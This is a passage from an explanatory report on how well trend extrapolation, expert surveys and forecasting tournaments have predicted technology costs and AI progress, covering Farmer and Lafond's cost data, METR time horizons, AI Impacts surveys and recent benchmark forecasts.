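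They therefore added a number, θ, for how much of one year's shock carries over into the next. A value of 0.63 matched the errors well. It widens the range in the ten-year example to between 15% and 90% of today's cost and raises the chance of no fall in cost from 7% to 13%. The match is less impressive because they chose θ to fit those same errors, although one value had to fit 20 different forecast lengths.

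Their forecast for solar modules, based on 33 yearly price changes, was that the price would keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. Without the correction for related shocks, that chance would have been about 1%.

The table gives figures for five of the technologies. A yearly log change of −0.10 is a fall of about 10%, and a change of −0.84 is a fall of 57%.

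| Technology | Average yearly log change in cost | σ | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 10 months |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 17 months |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 7 years |
| Beer in Japan | −0.03 | 0.05 | 23 years |
| Nuclear electricity | +0.13 | 0.22 | Cost rose |

Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. Across the data, σ was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected this, but they suggest that investors may be trading risk for return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

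Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear power. They chose which to remove using each technology's whole record, which a forecaster with six years of data would not have had. Their results therefore cover only technologies that turned out to improve. Someone who applied the rule to every promising technology would presumably have overestimated progress more often. Even for the remaining 53, forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to overestimate progress slightly.

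A second selection effect comes from which technologies have usable data. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, which excludes products that were never made or were soon abandoned. Flying cars, for example, have no cost series, so their failure never counts against extrapolation. Lafond and colleagues say that the database comes from published studies of learning and is not a representative sample. The three studies also share most of their data and some of their researchers, so they should count as one body of evidence rather than three confirmations.

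### Trends against experts on energy costs

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested trend models and experts on the same questions. In an expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists to estimate what a technology will cost in a later year and how far the actual cost might differ from that estimate. Meng and colleagues found six energy technologies for which such estimates existed, used Moore's and Wright's laws to make forecasts from various past years, and compared both sets of forecasts with the costs observed in 2019.

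The models' central forecasts came closer to the actual costs than the experts' did, and their ranges contained the actual costs more often. This comparison is fairer than Mullins's, in which experts and trend-watchers had answered different questions. When the team produced new forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models', even though the experts' earlier ranges had missed more often. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that retrospective reviews also find that experts are often seriously overconfident, with too many outcomes outside the ranges they gave.

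Both methods underestimated progress in almost all of the six technologies. Meng, Verdolini and their co-authors think the likely cause was a structural change in the energy sector, as policies, markets and social pressure all pushed in the same direction. A trend fitted to earlier years cannot include such a change. The problem may persist, since *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

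Six technologies are also a small sample. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, co-author Laura Diaz Anadon cautions that the study covers one period and a set of correlated technologies. If one wave of subsidies made several of them cheaper at once, the six forecast errors count as closer to one observation than six. Farmer and Lafond's wider sample showed a slight error in the opposite direction at long range, so it would be rash to conclude that trend forecasts are generally too cautious.

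Experts have also been too optimistic about costs. Farmer and Lafond cite a review which found that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Nuclear power was getting more expensive, while the technologies that experts were too pessimistic about were getting cheaper. Experts may have been slow to believe that technologies could differ so much in their rates of progress, although they could have seen this from measured trends.

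Forecasters still need judgement when they use a trend model. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the machines that make hydrogen from water, found that several defensible versions of Wright's law gave materially different forecasts even with the same learning rate. Forecasters have to decide whether production experience in one country lowers costs in another, and whether experience with one design of the machine lowers the cost of other designs. These choices can affect the forecast as much as the measured learning rate does.

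### Extrapolating AI progress

Trend extrapolation has had at least one early success in AI. In the 1995 first edition of their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. Gruetzemacher and colleagues credit them with correctly predicting that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Russell and Norvig had thirty years of data on an agreed rating scale and were forecasting only two years ahead. Few other AI forecasts have had all these advantages.

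The most cited AI trend today comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the model's success rate on the fitted curve is 50%.

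*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. We can test this trend as a forecast by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.6, which it released 346 days later, in February 2026.

- METR puts the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes.
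- At one doubling every 207 days, 346 days allow 346 / 207 = 1.67 doublings.
- The forecast for Opus 4.6 is 60 × 2^1.67 = 191 minutes, or 3.2 hours.
- METR (March 2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, put it at 11 hours 59 minutes.

The forecast was too low by a factor of 3.8. Between those two models, the horizon doubled about every 97 days, a little over twice as fast as the trend.

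METR changed its methods twice between the two measurements, but neither change explains the miss. In January 2026 it moved to a revised task suite, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from that version. The trend since 2019 is almost the same on the revised suite. In March METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. The correction made the gap smaller, since Opus 4.6 might have measured as high as 15 hours without it.

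The choice of starting year matters far more. The table applies the doubling times in *Time Horizon 1.1* to the same 346 days.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Implied horizon for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original suite | 207 days | 3.2 hours |
| Since 2019, revised suite | 196 days | 3.4 hours |
| Since 2023, revised suite | 131 days | 6.2 hours |
| Since 2024, revised suite | 89 days | 14.8 hours |
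| METR's estimate, March 2026 | – | 12.0 hours |

Only the first row is a true forecast, because METR calculated the others in January 2026 from data that included later models. The other rows show that a forecaster who believed progress had sped up in 2024 would have come much closer. But in February 2025 that faster trend would have covered little more than a year, which is a weak basis for a forecast. In Farmer and Lafond's data, forecasts based on more years of history had smaller errors.

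METR's estimates also have wide intervals, especially for the strongest models. Few of the tasks take a person many hours, so passing or failing a few of these long tasks can change a model's horizon a lot. In May 2026 METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider them robust. The 207-day trend would not have reached 16 hours until about June 2027, so a model reached that horizon more than a year early, but nobody can tell from these measurements how fast horizons have grown since.

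Farmer and Lafond's results suggest how surprising the 12-hour result is, given a central forecast of 3.2 hours. Doubling every 207 days is a yearly log change of 1.22, which is faster than any technology they studied. If the relationship they found between speed of improvement and volatility also holds for AI, the volatility σ would be about 0.95. For a forecast 346 days ahead based on six yearly changes, the log forecast error would then have a standard deviation of about 0.99, which gives a one-standard-deviation range of 1.2 to 8.6 hours. Twelve hours is 1.3 standard deviations above the central forecast, and an error at least that large in either direction should occur nearly one time in five.

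This calculation applies a relationship between product costs to test scores and extrapolates well beyond the fastest case in the data, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Still, an error of this size suggests that anyone who had quoted 3.2 hours without a range would have been badly overconfident. It is not good evidence that AI has permanently left its trend.

### When a trend bends

A fitted exponential continues forever, so a forecaster needs other evidence to predict when the trend will change. Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of building American coal-fired power stations fell for much of the twentieth century, then began to rise around 1980. Their error ranges include the effects of such breaks, because some of the 53 technologies had them. A forecaster can use the ranges to estimate how much breaks have increased forecast errors on average, but not to predict when the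 next one will come.

Trends in the use of a technology are even less likely to continue than trends in its cost. Farmer and Lafond noted in 2015 that solar energy could supply 20% of energy consumption by 2027 if it kept growing at its historical rate, but they warned that production departs from exponential growth more often than cost does. Solar still supplies well under a tenth of the world's energy. They contrasted their figure with an optimistic International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels would generate 16% of electricity in 2050, and the truth will almost certainly fall between the two. With closed cars, the forecaster had to guess the curve's ceiling because it could not be determined from the early data.

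METR's horizon has no obvious ceiling of that kind, since tasks can always be longer, but its growth depends on things that do have limits. Brundage wrote that a proper model of AI progress should include faster hardware, better algorithms, and the number and quality of researchers. He cited an analysis of several fields of computing, which found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware.

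A trend in scores doesn't show what drives it, just as Moore's law doesn't show production. The horizon may have doubled every few months because companies were rapidly increasing their spending on chips and researchers. If so, its growth could slow when spending slows, which an extrapolation based only on time would miss. Its growth could also speed up if AI systems took over much of the research. Forecasting these changes requires studying the inputs, whose own trends can also change.

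### What a score means for use

An accurate trend can still mislead people who care about something other than the quantity it measures. Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules, but the price a household pays for solar electricity also depends on installation, interest rates, sunshine and storage. Module prices fell much faster than some of those costs. Nagy and colleagues similarly point out that a transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from the single transistors sold decades ago, so the price per transistor is a crude measure of progress.

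The first thing to check about a time horizon is its success rate. A 50% horizon of 12 hours means that the model fails about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. If a project required success at five such tasks and failures were independent, the model would complete it only 3% of the time (0.5⁵). With an 80% success rate on each task, it would complete the project 33% of the time. Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on how easily someone can check the work and try again. A programmer can often test code in minutes, but a company may take years to discover a flaw in a contract.

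Brundage raised two further difficulties long before METR's series began. The first is how much help the system gets. A score that depends on an expert adjusting the system for each task represents less progress than the same score without the expert, but a chart would show them as equal. The second is whether separate abilities can be combined. His example was a customer service worker, whose job needs both language and perception. He wrote that one AI system may be impressive at language and another at perception without anyone being able to build a single system that does the job. A forecaster with an excellent trend line for each ability would still have to predict when somebody will combine them.

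## What AI experts have predicted since the 1950s

In a 1957 lecture, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that in a "visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as people do (quoted in Conversable Economist (2020), *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*). They had helped to found AI research and had co-written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. Simon gave the joint lecture on 14 November at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh, and a journal printed it the next year (Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*).

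Simon and Newell also made four forecasts with a ten-year deadline. The wording survives in an old mailing-list post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, whose writer copied it from another researcher's lecture notes.

| Forecast for 1967 | On a lenient reading | On a strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match | Never: no computer has held the title |
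| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1996, when a program proved a conjecture that people had posed | Possibly 2026 |
| A computer writes music in which critics find considerable aesthetic value | 1980s or 1990s, when a program composed in the style of Bach | No agreed date |
| Most theories in psychology are programs, or statements about programs | 1970s, but only in the study of thinking and memory | Never |

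In 1967 the best chess program played like an ordinary club member. Deep Blue won its match thirty years later, so the forecast took almost four times as long to come true as Simon and Newell had allowed. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess programmer who laughed when he heard the forecast, because he had read about the program behind it and knew too much about chess. His memory isn't perfect, since he dates the speech to 1956, but his reaction suggests that at least one informed person thought the deadline absurd at the time.

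Whether the theorem forecast has come true depends on what "discover" and "important" mean. The 1996 program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem unsolved since the 1930s, but a person had posed the question. In October 2026 OpenAI released the collection *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (cited in Klainerman (2026), *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). The Next Web counted 722 manuscripts in it, all by an unreleased model. Software has checked many of the proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Mathematicians usually need years to decide whether a result is important.

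The music forecast was less ambitious than it looks, because a computer at the University of Illinois had composed a string quartet before Simon spoke. The critics' opinion was still unknown, and nobody has polled them. The psychology forecast came closest to being fulfilled in Simon and Newell's own work. *Allen Newell* (2024), a National Academy of Sciences memoir, describes how Newell used computer simulation from 1955 onward to build a general theory of the mind. Many psychologists who study thinking took up the approach, but most of those who study personality, mental illness or social behaviour did not.

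Simon and Newell said they based the forecasts on recent developments and the speed of research. They had about two years of results and were forecasting ten years ahead. For those periods, Farmer and Lafond's formula for trend forecasts implies that uncertainty about the rate of progress contributes five times as much to the error as future shocks do (τ/m = 10/2). The formula describes costs, but any forecast based on a short burst of progress has the same uncertainty about the rate.

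Simon remained optimistic. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a man could do.

### The RAND panels of 1964

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, researchers at RAND, wanted forecasts that didn't depend on one or two confident people. For their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) they recruited about eighty experts and divided them into six panels, one of them on automation. They used RAND's Delphi method, in roughly these steps:

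1. Each expert writes down, alone, which developments to expect.
2. The organisers merge the answers into one list and ask everyone for the year by which each development is as likely as not to have happened.
3. They send back the median year and the range that contains the middle half of the answers. Anyone outside that range has to revise the answer or give a reason.
4. They circulate the reasons without names, and everyone answers again.

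The experts don't know who gave which answer, so nobody has to defer to a famous colleague or defend a position in public. Using the median also lets an expert answer "never". If five people say 1975, 1980, 1990, 2010 and never, the median is 1990, but there is no average.

The experts' answers usually move closer together from round to round, but they don't necessarily become more accurate. Only experts who give unusual dates have to justify them in writing, so some of the agreement may come from people moving to the middle to avoid that work.

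The central data storage facility and the "high-IQ machines", two of the vague forecasts discussed at the start, came from this study. The experts also expected automatic language translators in the 1970s, robots doing household chores and inspecting sewers by the late 1980s, and a machine that could score above 150 on an IQ test by about 1990. Translation programs existed in the 1970s, but they made many mistakes, and fluent translation took about forty years longer. Robot vacuum cleaners reached homes in large numbers only after 2002, and no robot yet does household chores in general. Programs that could read a wide range of test questions in English and answer them well appeared in the 2020s.

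These forecasts were mostly right about feasibility but decades too early, which fits the 16% success rate Mullins found for the study's forecasts. Anonymous rounds can reduce one overconfident expert's influence, but they can't help much when the whole panel is too optimistic.

Researchers still use the Delphi method. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts rated AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. Panels can be much smaller. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a Delphi study to choose research questions about AI forecasting, they invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part and 12 finished.

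### Dated predictions of human-level AI

Some early experts were less hopeful than Simon. In the early 1970s the British researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists after a lecture, asking when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Almost all expected it to take at least twenty years, with roughly equal numbers choosing twenty years, fifty and more than fifty. Citing only Simon's much better-known forecast gives the impression that the whole field made the same mistake.

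In *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI that the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, had gathered from books, papers and other published sources. Ninety-five of these gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single year. More than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. This was true of both old and recent predictions, so the expected date kept moving into the future.

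The usual explanation for why forecasters keep saying "twenty years" is that it is soon enough to be exciting and far enough away that nobody will hold them to it. A forecaster could also keep saying it sincerely. If the chance of a breakthrough is 3.4% every year, the chance of at least one within the next twenty years is about 50%, however long people have already waited. But after sixty years without a breakthrough, the forecaster should start to doubt the 3.4%, because the chance of waiting that long at that rate is 0.5³, or 12.5%. Such a wait is therefore some, but not overwhelming, evidence that people had been too optimistic.

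Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, later noticed that their public data did not separate experts from non-experts, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread a spreadsheet. When AI Impacts compared groups properly, researchers who worked on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose that subject.

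The mistaken finding is still cited. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, an article about a much later survey, cites 2012 research as showing that experts were no more accurate than the public. Armstrong and Sotala had compared the dates people gave, not how often they were right. They could hardly have measured accuracy, since most of the dates were still in the future. Wise's scored collection is better evidence that expertise adds little accuracy.

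### The AI Impacts surveys

Collections of published predictions leave out researchers who have never published one. So in 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators began inviting everyone who had recently published at leading AI conferences to take a survey. They have run it four times, with nearly the same questions. Other researchers ran a version in 2019, but according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), they changed so much of the wording that many answers aren't comparable.

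AI Impacts published the fourth survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio, gives the survey's main figures. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so they predate nearly two years of rapid progress.

The surveys ask researchers about two versions of human-level AI. In one, unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and in the other they can do the same for every *occupation*. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption, and assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. The table shows the year by which the combined answers give each version a 50% chance.

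| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts combines researchers' answers by averaging curves. It asks each person for three points, such as the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, and fits a smooth curve to them. The combined date is the year when the average of everyone's curves reaches 50%, which can differ from the median of the researchers' own 50% dates. Suppose Dora thinks there is an even chance within 10 years and Emil an even chance within 90, and both think the yearly chance never changes. The midpoint of their answers is 50 years, but the average of their curves reaches 50% after only 25 years, when Dora's chance is 82% and Emil's is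 18%.

Averaging curves can also give a later date than taking the median answer. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, reports a median individual answer of 100 years for full automation of labour, about twenty years less than the figure from the averaged curves. These choices matter enough that AI Impacts (2024) published a separate report by Tom Adamczewski on how to analyse the answers.

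### Why occupations come so much later than tasks

An occupation is made up of tasks, or is simply one large task. Machines that could do every task could therefore do every occupation, so the predicted date for automating all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks. In all four surveys, researchers put it decades later. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so the two groups should have held similar views. The wording must have caused most of the gap.

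The gap is much smaller for the near future. In 2023 the combined answers gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years between the dates given a 50% chance.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expected AI that could do everything better than people to sit largely unused for generations. That reading assumes they had thought about both events together, and most of them probably hadn't. People who got the occupation question began by estimating when several specific jobs could be automated, then named one they thought would be among the last to go. They therefore had a difficult case in mind when they answered about "every occupation". People who got the task question may have imagined a generally clever machine without looking for the hardest task. Some people may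 also have thought about licences, trade unions and customers' preferences when they considered occupations, although they were told to ignore adoption.

Experts' forecasts also depend on the form of answer a survey requests. AI Impacts asks some researchers for the year in which the chance of reaching an AI milestone will hit a given level, and others for the chance of reaching it by a given year. The second group's answers tend to imply later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

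Most researchers probably work out a date for human-level AI only when they answer a survey, and the wording of the question affects which considerations come to mind. The year 2042 is a poor summary of what the field believes, because a nearly equivalent question gives 2098. Anyone who uses the surveys should quote both dates and treat the uncertainty as larger than the 56 years between them, since individual researchers also disagree widely.

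Changes over time are more informative than the dates themselves because the wording of the questions stayed nearly the same, but they still need careful interpretation. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved two years earlier while the date for occupations moved about 26 years later, so the survey gave no clear sign of growing optimism. Since then, both dates have moved earlier twice. The largest move came between mid-2022 and October 2023, when ChatGPT made language models famous. The dates moved 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on the question, according to the survey paper as quoted in IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*.

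Over eight years, researchers' expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18. If they had kept the date they gave in 2016, the wait would have fallen by only eight years. A forecaster who expects to keep moving a date earlier should move it now, so repeated revisions in one direction suggest that researchers reacted slowly to progress. But there have been only three revisions, and one was tiny.

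### Who answers

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the latest survey and got 2,052 responses, or 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 responses. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who answer differ from those who don't. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts found that most of the groups it could compare had responded at similar rates, but it could not check whether people who responded already had different opinions about AI from those who didn't. Katja Grace argues in her *FAQ* on the method that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the surveys are.

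The choice of whom to invite may matter more. According to Portfolio, the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names. These researchers know the most about unreleased systems, but they also have a financial interest in optimism, so having too few of them could bias the predicted dates in either direction. Everyone in the sample has chosen to work on AI, which may make them more hopeful about it than other scientists would be.

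AI researchers now disagree about whether artificial general intelligence already exists. Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined artificial general intelligence as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% thought it already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, but 52% of all respondents thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small and may be unrepresentative, but it shows how much such a definition leaves to judgement. People may never all agree on when a forecast of human-level AI came true.

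### Milestones that have come due

The surveys also cover narrower achievements, which are easier to check. The table compares some of the 2016 survey's median predicted dates with what happened.

| Milestone | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 2019 | Late: people were still winning |
| Win the World Series of Poker | About 2020 | Roughly on time: a program beat leading professionals in 2019, though not in that tournament |
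| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Late: no robot could |
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | About 2024 | Two or three years early |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | About 2026 | About three years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | About 2050 | About 25 years early, by developers' own tests in 2025 |

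If researchers were well calibrated, about half of the milestones would arrive before their median dates. Six milestones that happen to be easy to judge aren't enough to test that, but they suggest that researchers were too pessimistic about writing, programming and mathematics, and too optimistic about laundry, which requires a robot to handle soft objects. The same kind of language model was behind all three early arrivals, so researchers could have made all three errors because they failed to foresee one development.

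The forecasts for mathematics were the furthest off, because few researchers in 2016 expected a system trained mainly to predict text to learn to write proofs. Angry Birds was harder than it looked, because each new level requires a player to predict how a pile of blocks will fall, with only a few shots to learn from. It had looked easy compared with mathematics because programs had just mastered many older video games.

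In the 2023 survey, researchers expected 21 of 32 milestones sooner than they had a year earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that they gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do each of two coding tasks by 2028: build a payment processing site from scratch, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents could do both by 2026, at least in ordinary cases. Researchers gave the same odds to AI producing a song that nobody could tell from a new one by a popular musician. Programs now produce convincing songs in seconds, but determining whether they meet that standard would require a blind test with listeners who know the musician's work well.

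## Recent AI forecasts with probabilities or dates, checked against results

The AI Impacts surveys can show whether a milestone came before or after researchers' median date, but a median alone isn't enough to tell how surprised they should have been. Since 2022, several groups have collected AI forecasts that give probabilities or deadlines only a few years away, and enough of these forecasts have reached their dates to be checked against results.

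### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 169 people made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 of them were superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, and 89 were experts. The rules rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

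The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers are now known. The table gives the probability each group assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
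| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

No single row proves much, because an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five. The four together are harder to attribute to chance. The probability of all four happening can't exceed that of the least likely one, so the superforecasters' figures implied at most a 2.3% chance of what happened, and the experts' at most 8.6%. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 3 in 100,000, but the results weren't independent, since better language models would raise all four. The institute chose to highlight these four questions, so they may be among the forecasters' worst forecasts.

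Over all the resolved questions, experts in their own fields were no more accurate than superforecasters. The climate questions suggest why, even though the experts were more accurate on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, against forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. They may have understood AI better, or they may simply have been optimistic about the technology they study, and optimistic forecasts happened to be more accurate for AI.

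Individual forecasters of both kinds easily beat a sample of the educated public, but they failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and these rules do well on such questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

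The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on the distant future to trust, but it found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of existential risk. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

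### A standing panel of experts

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the early results. Experts disagreed with one another about as much as each was unsure of their own forecast, and most of their forecasts fell far short of the warnings from heads of AI companies.

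One survey question was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of difficult programming problems that its organisers keep renewing. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, reaching the experts' 2030 figure almost five years early. The score came from problems published for the third quarter of 2025, and models may do worse on later sets, but the institute will count this score when it settles the question for 2026.

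The experts were wrong about the score, but the small number of problems makes this weaker evidence that they misjudged the ability it measures. A reader commented on the institute's post that the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. A model with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62% could plausibly score five out of 15.

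In spring 2026 the panel forecast what METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate would be at the end of the year. The horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

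METR's doubling times help to explain the forecasts. There were 255 days between the opening of the survey and the end of the year. Starting from 1.5 hours, and assuming that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon:

- doubling every 207 days, METR's original figure for the trend since 2019, gives 3.5 hours;
- doubling every 131 days, its figure since 2023, gives 5.8 hours;
- doubling every 89 days, its figure since 2024, gives 10.9 hours.

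The panel's medians match the slowest of these rates, but for later years the panel expected even slower progress. If the horizon doubled every 207 days, it would reach eight hours in about September 2027. The median superforecaster expected that in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, made a similar mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misread benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated the first rise more like one from 10% to 12%.

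In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025, and he puts it at 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected errors in 42% of the problems that June (Epoch AI, June 2026, "FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)"), so scores from before and after the correction aren't strictly comparable, but the correction can't have turned a score near 32% into one near 94%.

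When 264 experts and superforecasters from the panel answered the same question again nine months later, both groups predicted a larger effect of AI on society by 2040 than they had before, and the superforecasters' predictions moved about twice as far. If AGI comes this century, the median expert still expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

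### Forecasters who expected fast progress

In a survey by the newsletter AI Digest, 421 people who follow AI closely forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for 2025 with the outcomes.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
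|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 is a human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2%, soon revised to 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software faults | 55%, soon revised to 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
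| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark results far more accurately than those in the 2022 tournament, but they forecast only one year ahead and had seen two more years of language models. Two of their five median forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 were no more accurate than the rest, so accurate one-year benchmark forecasts are little reason to trust someone's longer timeline.

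Faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified may partly explain the overestimate. Epoch doubted that they had held down scores, because it thought only 5% to 10% of the problems had errors. OpenAI then audited 138 of the 500 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions (The Decoder, undated, "OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on"). That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, so a model that hadn't seen the answers could not have reached the median forecast of 88%.

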